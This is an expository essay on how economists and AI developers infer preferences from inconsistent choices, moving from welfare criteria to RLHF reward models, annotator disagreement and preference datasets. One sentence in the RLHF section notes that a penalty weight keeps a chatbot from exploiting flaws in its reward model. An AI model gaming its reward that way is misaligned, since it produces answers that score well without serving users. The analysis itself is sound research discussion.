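A planner who can't tell which explanation is right might try to avoid relying on any of them. In *Beyond Revealed Preference*, Bernheim and Rangel (2008) judge welfare by choices alone. Under their criterion, x is better for a person than y if the person never chooses y when x is available. Choosing y even once when x is available prevents this ranking, so the criterion does not rank two lunches that a person chooses between 70/30, or even 99/1.

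Bernheim and Rangel prove that their ranking never forms a cycle, such as A above B, B above C and C above A, as long as the planner knows what the person would choose from every finite menu. They also prove that no other criterion that respects every choice can rank a pair that theirs leaves unranked.

With noisy choices, however, the criterion may rank very little. Under the Boltzmann rule, every option on every menu has some chance of being chosen, so the criterion ranks nothing, not even €9 above €8. Bernheim and Rangel prove that the criterion approaches the standard welfare criterion as departures from standard choice become small, but they measure a departure by how far the chosen option is from the best one, not by how often people choose it. Rare but large errors therefore still prevent a ranking. But if errors can never reverse a utility gap of more than, say, 1.4, the criterion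 correctly ranks every pair with a larger gap.

Choices that vary with mood need not conflict. Bernheim and Rangel treat hunger and random moods as part of the person's situation, and describe each option by what the person would consume in every mood. A customer who eats x in one mood and y in another may then be following a single consistent plan. To use this approach, the planner must already know that moods cause the variation.

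For errors, Bernheim and Rangel suggest disregarding choices people make when they misunderstand their options. Their example is American visitors to Britain who step into the road after looking only to the left. Evidence other than choices can identify such cases. If someone chooses differently when some of the information is written down, and we learn that the room was dark, we have a reason to disregard that choice. This approach is harder to apply when someone answers the same question differently on the same screen a few minutes later, because neither answer is obviously worse informed.

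They also consider following the more frequent choice, which would rank x above y, but they see two problems. There are many ways to count how often someone chooses an option, and people may choose best in situations that are rare. Someone who usually misreads insurance contracts might choose well only when an adviser explains them.

Asking the customer to choose between the three policies would not settle the matter either. Bernheim and Rangel point out that a choice between ways of choosing is one more choice. A planner would need a further reason to let it overrule the customer's daily choices.

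### The ranking that fits best

Apesteguia and Ballester, in *A Measure of Rationality and Welfare*, use choice frequencies. For each possible ranking of the options, they count how many available options rank above the chosen one in each observation. Those options would have to swap places with the chosen one to make the choice consistent with the ranking. They then average this count over all observations and select the ranking with the lowest average. They call that lowest average the swaps index.

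If someone chooses x over y 70 per cent of the time, ranking x first requires one swap in 30 per cent of observations, and ranking y first requires one in 70 per cent. The method therefore ranks x first, with an index of 0.3. The lower the index, the more reason there is to trust the ranking.

The method can directly contradict Bernheim and Rangel's, because it also uses indirect evidence. Suppose a person's choices are distributed as follows:

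| Menu | Choice | Share of all observations |
|---|---|---|
| x and y | x | 45% |
| y and z | y | 45% |
| x and z | z | 5% |
| x, y and z | y | 5% |

The ranking x, y, z fits best, with an index of 0.1, because only the last two rows conflict with it. But this person never chooses x when z is available, so Bernheim and Rangel's criterion ranks z above x.

Apesteguia and Ballester prove that their method finds a person's true ranking if, for every pair of options, the person chooses the better one more often than the worse one across the menus that contain both. This condition holds for fixed utilities with independent, identically distributed errors, for trembles that affect fewer than half of choices, and for people who save effort by choosing less accurately. It can fail if people often overlook good options. Lu and Netzer extend the method to shoppers who can buy any quantity of each good,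 and find that the corresponding condition holds in some models but not in others.

Biased errors also violate the condition. For the person with noisy coding described earlier, the swaps method would rank the sure €8 above the gamble that earns them more on average.

If tastes vary, the manager cannot use a ranking of x and y to decide whether to leave the choice open. The method also doesn't account for how strongly the person feels on each occasion. If the gaps of +1 and −3 in the earlier example reflect real tastes and not errors, always serving y is better on average than always serving x, and leaving the choice open is better than either, but the method still ranks x first.

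### The cost of noise in money

Other economists estimate how much money people lose by choosing inconsistently. In *Deciphering the Noise*, Alekseev, Harrison and colleagues (2018) studied how a sample of the Danish population chose between risky options. They fit a model of preferences that allows for noise in people's choices, then used the estimated preferences and noise to calculate how much money people lost because of the noise. *Essays in Behavioral Labor and Welfare Economics* describes the method.

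For example, a person with square-root utility values an even chance of €20 the same as a certain €5. If they could have a sure €8 instead, they lose €3 each time they mistakenly choose the gamble. If they do this 30 per cent of the time, they lose an average of 90 cents per choice, or 11 per cent of the €8 they could have had. Alekseev and colleagues found that such losses were small compared with everyday economic activity but considerable compared with the stakes in the experiment. Older people and people with less education or lower incomes lost more.

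These are losses only if the noise is error. Someone who gambles 30 per cent of the time because they like the mixture loses nothing, though an analyst could fit the same model to their choices. The larger losses among older people might also partly reflect greater variation in their tastes.

Effort complicates the estimates even if the noise is error. Belzil and Jagelka (2025), in *Separating Preferences from Endogenous Effort and Cognitive Noise in Observed Decisions*, found in a large set of experimental data that the noise in people's choices varied with the costs and benefits of effort. In the canteen example, the effort model implies that mistakes cost the customer 25 cents a day and the effort of choosing costs another 8 cents. Avoiding every mistake without help would take a further 61 cents' worth of effort, which is more than the 25 cents it would save. The customer is therefore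 not being careless by their own standards, but would still be better off if someone who knew the right answer chose for them.

### Is there a preference beneath the noise?

Calculating how much an error harms someone requires a true preference to compare the choice with. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, argue that such a preference may not exist. They use "preference purification" to mean trying to work out what people would have chosen if they had reasoned without mistakes. In their view, this treats a human being as a perfectly rational agent trapped inside a faulty psychological shell. Economists have no psychological theory of this inner agent and assume that it has consistent preferences.

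Infante and colleagues illustrate the problem with Joe, who picks cake or fruit in a cafeteria depending on which is displayed more prominently. They also imagine SuperReasoner, who has Joe's feelings but unlimited attention, information, intelligence and self-control. SuperReasoner knows exactly how healthy the fruit is and how much he would enjoy the cake. But these facts may not determine which is better overall, and he may still feel drawn to whichever is more prominent. Infante and colleagues can find no principle of sound reasoning that he would violate by following this inclination. If there is none, removing every reasoning error from Joe's choices would not make them consistent.

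They write mainly about choices that vary with how the options are presented, but the same argument applies to choices that vary for no visible reason. If the canteen customer sometimes misreads the menu, SuperReasoner would always choose x. If the customer's reasons do not determine the choice and a passing inclination does, SuperReasoner might also choose x on 70 per cent of days. The utility gap of 0.85 would then describe how often the inclination favours x, and choosing y would not be a mistake.

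Infante and colleagues accept that some choices are clearly mistakes. A household that buys the same energy from a more expensive supplier has presumably made one, because everyone would rather pay less for the same thing. The same reasoning would apply to choosing a dominated lottery, but not to most of the choices people often change when asked again.

Thinking harder may not lead people to a single set of true preferences. When Leonard Savage, one of the founders of expected utility theory, first saw Allais's questions, his answers violated the theory. He then rewrote the options as tickets in a lottery, changed one of his answers and felt that he had corrected an error. Infante and colleagues don't object to this, but they see no reason to think that his reasoning led to the only correct answer. Someone who started from a different version of the question might have changed the other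 answer instead.

Defenders of purification have also questioned whether it needs an inner agent. *The Econ within or the Econ above* distinguishes procedural from structural rationality, roughly the difference between reasoning well and having attitudes that fit together. Purification can then aim at a coherent set of preferences without assuming a hidden reasoner already holds them. This answers the psychological objection but doesn't settle the canteen case, because always preferring x and always preferring y are equally coherent.

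Others defend an approach that doesn't rely on hidden preferences. Thoma (2021), in *On the Possibility of an Anti-Paternalist Behavioural Welfare Economics*, argues that Bernheim and Rangel's framework withstands this kind of criticism if economists rethink why they measure welfare by choices. Bernheim (2021), in *In defense of behavioral welfare economics*, also answers Sugden's objections. But when a person's choices split 70/30, Bernheim and Rangel's framework gives no ranking unless the planner has grounds for disregarding some of the choices.

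Infante and colleagues suggest two alternatives. First, economists could keep their models but stop claiming to have discovered people's true preferences. For example, a doctor who must decide how to treat an unconscious patient might have only the patient's inconsistent answers to an old survey. The doctor could adjust the answers to fit a consistent model without believing that the patient had those exact preferences. The second is Sugden's opportunity criterion, which is based on people's freedom to choose and makes no reference to preferences. It would favour leaving the canteen choice open, even for a customer who makes errors. *Preference purification in behavioural welfare economics* describes a similar divide in the wider field, between approaches that require a person's welfare to be independent of context and approaches that defer to the consumer.

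### When welfare has no single ranking

If a person's preferences are incomplete, there may be no fact about which option is better for them. In the earlier example, an even chance of €20 (R) was worth €5 under one of the person's two utility functions and €10 under the other. Replacing R with a sure €8 is therefore a gain of €3 under the first function and a loss of €2 under the second. A planner can report this range, but choosing a single figure within it would require weighting the two functions, and the person has no such weights.

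Bernheim and Rangel's criterion suits this case better than it suits errors. If the person's choices vary only when the two utility functions disagree, the criterion ranks exactly the pairs on which the functions agree. The swaps method would also rank R against €8, even if the person chose between them only by which appeared first on the screen.

People left to make such choices themselves can still end up worse off. Someone who has €9 might exchange it for R and later exchange R for €8. Neither exchange goes against their preferences, but together they lose the person €1. A planner who treated every unranked pair as equally good could cause the same loss through two separate reforms. The planner could avoid this by making only unambiguous improvements. Under Bernheim and Rangel's criterion, a series of such improvements can never lead back to its starting point. But this rule favours whatever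 the person already has, because the planner could not move someone from R to €8 or from €8 to R.

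## What a preference-learning system should infer from inconsistent choices

Developers train chatbots on people's choices between answers, and these choices are inconsistent too. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, annotators pick the better of two answers to the same prompt. Developers use these picks to train a reward model, which scores any answer, and then adjust the chatbot to produce answers that score well.

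The usual reward model assumes the Bradley–Terry form of choice, as Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, explain. This is the Boltzmann rule for two options, with β set to 1 and the score in place of utility. Training searches for the scores that make the observed picks most probable. If annotators pick x over y 70 per cent of the time and P is the model's probability for x, the average log-probability of a pick is

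0.7 ln P + 0.3 ln(1 − P).

This is highest at P = 0.7, which again gives a gap of 0.85, whether the annotators made mistakes, changed their minds or disagreed with one another.

### Ten annotators, asked twice

Suppose ten annotators compare x and y, and seven pick x. At least three explanations fit:

- Independent answers: each annotator picks x with probability 0.7 on every occasion.
- Fixed views: seven annotators always pick x and three always pick y.
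- Forced guesses: four annotators prefer x, and the other six have no preference but have to pick something, so they guess.

With forced guesses, y gets about 30 per cent of the picks even though nobody prefers it.

| Explanation | Picks of x | Same answer when asked again | Would abstain if allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent answers | 70% | 58% | 0% |
| Fixed views | 70% | 100% | 0% |
| Forced guesses | 70% | 70% | 60% |

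If the answers were independent, each annotator would repeat their first answer 58 per cent of the time, given the 42 per cent switching rate worked out earlier, and all ten would do so only about 0.4 per cent of the time. Asking each annotator once more is therefore nearly enough to tell independent answers from fixed views. The repeat should come much later, because annotators who remember their first answer may stick to it to look consistent.

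Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, prove a general version of this. Count a pick of x as +1 and a pick of y as −1, and let τ be the variance of annotators' personal averages. Then τ measures lasting disagreement between people, and

P(two annotators differ) − P(one annotator differs from their own earlier answer) = τ/2.

Two annotators drawn from a large pool disagree 42 per cent of the time under all three explanations. An annotator asked the same question twice gives different answers 42, 0 and 30 per cent of the time, respectively, so τ is 0, 0.84 and 0.24.

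Asking annotators the same question repeatedly is not enough to tell whether they are guessing. If half of them picked x 94.5 per cent of the time and the other half 45.5 per cent, the first two columns would look the same as they do for forced guesses. Letting annotators abstain would separate the two cases. Saravanan and colleagues prove that anonymous forced picks identify only the average preference. A developer also needs repeated questions to learn τ and abstentions to learn the share of people with no clear preference.

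One proposed rule is that the system should ask for more information if many people would abstain. If few would abstain but lasting disagreement is high, it should personalize its answers. Otherwise, it should treat the variation as noise. The rule was tested only on simulated data built to match the theory.

The data don't justify treating the rest as noise. An annotator who picks x 70 per cent of the time may sometimes misread the answers or want different things on different days, and either would produce the 58 per cent agreement rate. Lasting disagreement is also ambiguous, because annotators may have different values or may read the instructions differently.

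### How optimization picks an interpretation

Once the reward model is ready, developers adjust the chatbot to earn a high score without moving too far from its starting behaviour. If r(a) is the score of answer a, π₀(a) its initial probability and π(a) its new one, the usual method maximizes

Σ π(a)r(a) − λ Σ π(a) ln[π(a)/π₀(a)].

The second sum measures how far the new behaviour diverges from the old, and λ is the weight of the penalty. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) gives the solution as π(a) ∝ π₀(a) exp(r(a)/λ).

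Suppose the chatbot can answer only x or y and starts out giving each half the time. With a score gap of 0.85, the penalty weight determines how often it gives x:

| Penalty weight λ | Share of x |
|---|---|
| 2 | 60% |
| 1 | 70% |
| 0.5 | 84% |
| 0.1 | 99.98% |

This is the same maximization as for the person who likes to mix if the start is even and λ replaces 1/β. A developer who sets λ to 1 reproduces the annotators' split, as if the variation itself were worth having. Setting λ to 0.1 removes almost all of it, as if it were error.

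Developers usually choose λ to keep the chatbot from exploiting flaws in the reward model, a function of the penalty that Liu and colleagues explain. The result also depends on how often the chatbot gives x before training. If it starts at 20 per cent, training with a penalty weight of 1 raises this to 37 per cent, which matches neither the annotators' split nor their majority view.

The table shows how often a user would get the answer that is better for them at that moment, assuming the chatbot's users resemble the annotators. The last column also assumes that the chatbot shows both answers and that users make mistakes as often as annotators do.

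| Why 30% of picks favour y | Almost always x | 70/30 split | User picks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors | 100% | 70% | 70% |
| Changing tastes | 70% | 58% | 100% |
| Lasting disagreement | 70% | 58% | 100% |

Copying the split is never the best policy in this table, but it makes sense if users want the mixture itself, or if a developer thinks it fair that people who prefer y sometimes get it. Without any penalty, the chatbot would give x every time. Raheja and Pochhi report that other researchers call this preference collapse and have found that it most affects groups with little representation in the data.

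### What pairs hide about groups of people

Averaging can even reverse the ranking. In an example from *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025), 90 per cent of people slightly prefer y, valuing it at 1 and x at 0.5. The other 10 per cent find y offensive and value it at −10 and x at 0.5. Under the Boltzmann rule with β = 1, the majority pick y 62 per cent of the time and the minority almost never do. Overall, y gets 56 per cent of the picks, so a reward model trained on the pooled picks ranks it first. But the average value of y is −0.1, compared with 0.5 for x. The minority's strong dislike of y affects the pooled data little more than a firm preference for x would.

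Developers could try to avoid this by finding the groups in the data and fitting a reward model to each. However, Saravanan and colleagues cite work by Keertana Chidambaram and colleagues showing that pairwise choices are generally not enough to identify hidden groups. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) gives this as a reason to collect richer feedback.

Populations with different preferences can produce the same pairwise choices. In one population, half the people rank three answers x, y, z and the other half rank them z, y, x. In another, all six possible rankings are equally common. Every pair splits 50/50 in both populations, so a system that has only one anonymous pairwise choice from each person cannot tell them apart. It could if people chose the best of the three, because nobody in the first population would pick y and a third of the second would.

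### Picks without a preference behind them

All of this assumes that annotators have preferences. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that many do not, at least on the questions about values that matter most for training chatbots. They draw on survey research since the 1960s, which found that people often answer questions they have no opinion about, and form other opinions on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind.

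Some people in preference datasets rated the same or nearly the same material more than once. In PRISM, a dataset of people's ratings of chatbot answers, the two ratings differed by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale in 136 of 683 cases (20 per cent). One person rated the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100 at different times. In PluriHarms, where people rate how harmful a request is, one person rated two similar requests for help sabotaging a nuclear reactor at 100 and 0.

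Ghafouri and colleagues sorted the 44 PRISM cases with identical material and large differences into four types:

| Type | Cases | Suggested treatment |
|---|---|---|
| No opinion | 25 | Exclude the rating or reduce its weight |
| Opinion formed on the spot | 14 | Improve the question and interpret with caution |
| Fault in the measurement | 4 | Fix the task or screen annotators |
| Real but unsettled preference | 1 | Use for training |

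Ghafouri and colleagues selected these 44 ratings for their inconsistency, so the share with no opinion behind them (25, or 57 per cent) does not apply to ratings in general. They also sorted the ratings partly by content, counting a rating as having no opinion behind it when the material, such as a greeting, gives no plausible basis for a preference. Their finding that all the inconsistent ratings of generic material were of this type therefore follows largely from the definition.

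Ghafouri and colleagues also report that more consistent people in PluriHarms rated requests as more harmful, by 13 points on average, and that removing the least consistent people changed the majority verdict on 18.6 per cent of requests. This is a problem for anyone who expects errors to average out, but it does not show that the consistent people were right. Someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent, so the scale could produce part of the relationship between consistency and harm ratings. The researchers leave open whether removing or down-weighting inconsistent people would improve a reward model.

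They accept random utility for some inconsistent choices. They agree that a developer can infer a weak preference when an annotator picks one answer in 75 per cent of contexts because different legitimate considerations come to mind. But they object to treating a guess, or a reaction to wording, in the same way. A more flexible noise model could fit all three kinds of choice, but a developer would still need to know which picks to discard.

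### Changing β instead of the model

Researchers have long tried to deal with inconsistency by adjusting β. In *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues, 2022), people first give feedback in pursuit of a goal the researchers assign. Because the researchers know the right answers, they can estimate β for each kind of feedback, such as comparisons or demonstrations. In simulations, using these estimates gave better inferences than setting β to 1 by default, even when the simulated people had systematic biases.

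Setting β too high did more harm than setting it too low. Suppose someone mistakenly picks an option that is worse by one unit of utility. With β = 1, the true utilities give this pick a probability of 27 per cent, so the observer still considers them plausible. With β = 5, the probability is 0.7 per cent, and the observer nearly rules them out after one mistake.

Later researchers let β vary with the annotator's expertise or with signs of difficulty, such as clicks and time spent. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, set it separately for each pick. They assume that people have true preferences that biases sometimes hide. A language model estimates the probability D that a pick reflects a known bias, such as anchoring on the first figure mentioned, and

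β = 1 / (1 + exp(−k[θ − D])),

where θ sets the level of suspicion at which a pick starts to lose influence and k sets how sharply it does so.

The method was tested on questions with a known best answer, using simulated choices that favoured the biased answer three times out of four. A small language model gave the best answer 42.4 per cent of the time before training, 1.8 per cent after training with β fixed at 1, and 67.6 per cent after training with adjusted β. The method made almost no difference for the kinds of bias that the judging model could hardly detect.

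The adjustment can overturn a majority. Suppose three of four picks favour y, but the judge flags them as possibly biased and assigns them β = 0.1, while the one pick of x gets β = 0.9. The best-fitting scores then put x ahead by about 1.7, whereas β = 1 for every pick would put y ahead by 1.1. Overturning the majority is reasonable when x is the correct answer to a probability problem, but when the choice is a matter of taste, it replaces the annotators' preference with the judge's assessment. Horter and colleagues acknowledge the risk of paternalism and limit the method to biases that psychologists have documented.

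A fitted β does not necessarily measure error. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) fits a similar scale but does not assume that it recovers annotators' noise, because some disagreement is legitimate.

### Letting people say that they cannot compare

Annotators may also choose inconsistently because an answer is better in one way and worse in another. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) describes a person with two utility functions who, when forced to choose, weighs them slightly differently each time. Suppose answer x is better than the alternative by 2 units for accuracy and worse by 1.6 for kindness. If the weight on accuracy averages one half, with a standard deviation of 0.106, the person picks x about 70 per cent of the time. If x were also better by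 1.6 units for kindness, they would pick it every time.

An observer who assumes a single utility function would conclude that this person makes errors, and makes more of them when the two criteria conflict, a pattern that no single β can describe. The formula also fits someone whose priorities change from day to day, so forced choices cannot distinguish indecision from changing preferences in this case.

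Benavoli and colleagues let people keep both options instead of choosing one. In a simulation, their method recovered two hidden utility functions from 100 such choices among 60 options, though only up to a rescaling that leaves the choices unchanged. The method assumes that people keep both options because their criteria conflict. People who keep both because they cannot tell the options apart, or do not care which they get, would require a different model.

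### What to collect

No single kind of data separates all the explanations, but several together can rule out most of them.

| Data | What they can show | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|
| The same question, much later | How far people differ from one another and from themselves | Whether a switch is an error or a change of taste |
| Questions with a known right answer | How often annotators make mistakes | Whether they judge their own tastes as accurately |
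| Options to abstain or call a tie | How many picks are forced guesses | Why people cannot choose |
| An openly offered mixture | Whether people accept or want variety | Whether they like mixing or are undecided |
| Three or more answers at once | Hidden groups, and choices that break the Boltzmann rule | The cause, if the choices follow the rule |
| Response times | Which comparisons are close, and sometimes which answer people prefer when noise is lopsided | How much of the time went on reading, since answers differ in length |
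| Stated reasons | Which standard the annotator applied | Whether the reason came before the choice |

Repeating questions need not be expensive. Saravanan and colleagues and Ghafouri and colleagues both suggest repeating only a small share of them. A sensible start is to do this and let annotators abstain. If each annotator answers consistently but they disagree with each other, the developer should ask for their reasons before personalizing anything. One annotator may take "helpful" to mean informative and another to mean comforting, in which case clearer instructions might remove the disagreement.

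A developer can use questions with known answers to estimate how much inconsistency comes from mistakes. Annotators who get 5 per cent of such questions wrong would switch answers on about 10 per cent of repeats. If they switch on 42 per cent of equally difficult questions about their own preferences, mistakes of this kind explain only part of the switching. The developer can then show people both of their answers and ask which they would keep. Someone who made a mistake should want to correct one of them, while someone whose taste changed may stand by both. This is only a guide, because people may also pick one to appear consistent.

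### When only the picks are available

Most datasets contain one anonymous pick per person and question. A system with only this data should allow for several explanations and choose actions that do reasonably well under all of them. In the earlier table, almost always giving x beats letting the user pick only if errors are more likely than not to be the cause. Asking takes the user's time, so it makes most sense when the stakes are high or the answer will apply to many later decisions.

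The system should also avoid false confidence. Ghosal and colleagues recommend guessing low if the system has to guess β. It should also give less weight to early choices by people who are still learning what they like.

In a model by Benavoli and colleagues, uncertainty about a person's preferences can give a software assistant a reason to let them decide. The assistant can carry out its own proposal, do nothing, or leave the decision to the person. If it is certain which option is better and believes that the person makes errors, letting them decide can only lower the expected result. In 1,000 simulations with 30 noisy choices each, an assistant that used only its single best estimate of the person's utilities never let the person decide, while versions that tracked their uncertainty sometimes did.

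### Keeping the rule for prediction

Developers can still reasonably use the Boltzmann rule. It is easy to fit, works with many kinds of feedback and needs only one extra parameter. If they only need to predict what share of people will pick x over y, 70 per cent is the right answer under every explanation, as long as the people and circumstances stay the same.

Its predictions are also easy to check. Under the rule, the log-odds for x over y and for y over z add up to the log-odds for x over z. If people pick x over y and y over z 70 per cent of the time each, they should pick x over z 84 per cent of the time. *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) builds a measure from the log-odds around cycles of three options like this one, and it is zero exactly when a set of preferences fits the Bradley–Terry form. If it isn't zero, no single set of scores can reproduce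 the choices under the rule, but a zero doesn't show why people's choices vary.

Aguiar (2026), in *Tabular Foundation Models and the Unity of Economic Behaviour*, tests one version of the rule on data from 1,000 American adults who completed 26 lists of choices about risk, delayed payments, losses and sharing money. In each list, the offers change row by row and the person says where they would switch from one option to the other. Aguiar used a pretrained model to summarize each person's other answers, then applied one utility function, with Boltzmann choice probabilities, to every list. The predicted switching point was within two rows of the real one 66 per cent of the time, compared with 40 per cent for a forecast based on the typical person. When Aguiar fitted the utility function without any answers from the kind of choice it had to predict, the figure was still 63 per cent.

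These results support a common ranking of options more than they support the rule's account of noise, because Aguiar predicted the most likely answer, which stays the same whatever the value of β. Aguiar also notes that using the utilities to judge people's welfare on new menus requires the further assumption that the summary of each option stays stable when the menu changes.

Prediction is also easier to defend when the task is narrow. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that learning a single reward function is suitable mainly where people are willing to weigh their values on one scale. A developer could reasonably use one to predict which of two summaries readers will find clearer, but using one for a general assistant is much harder to justify because users want different things at different times.
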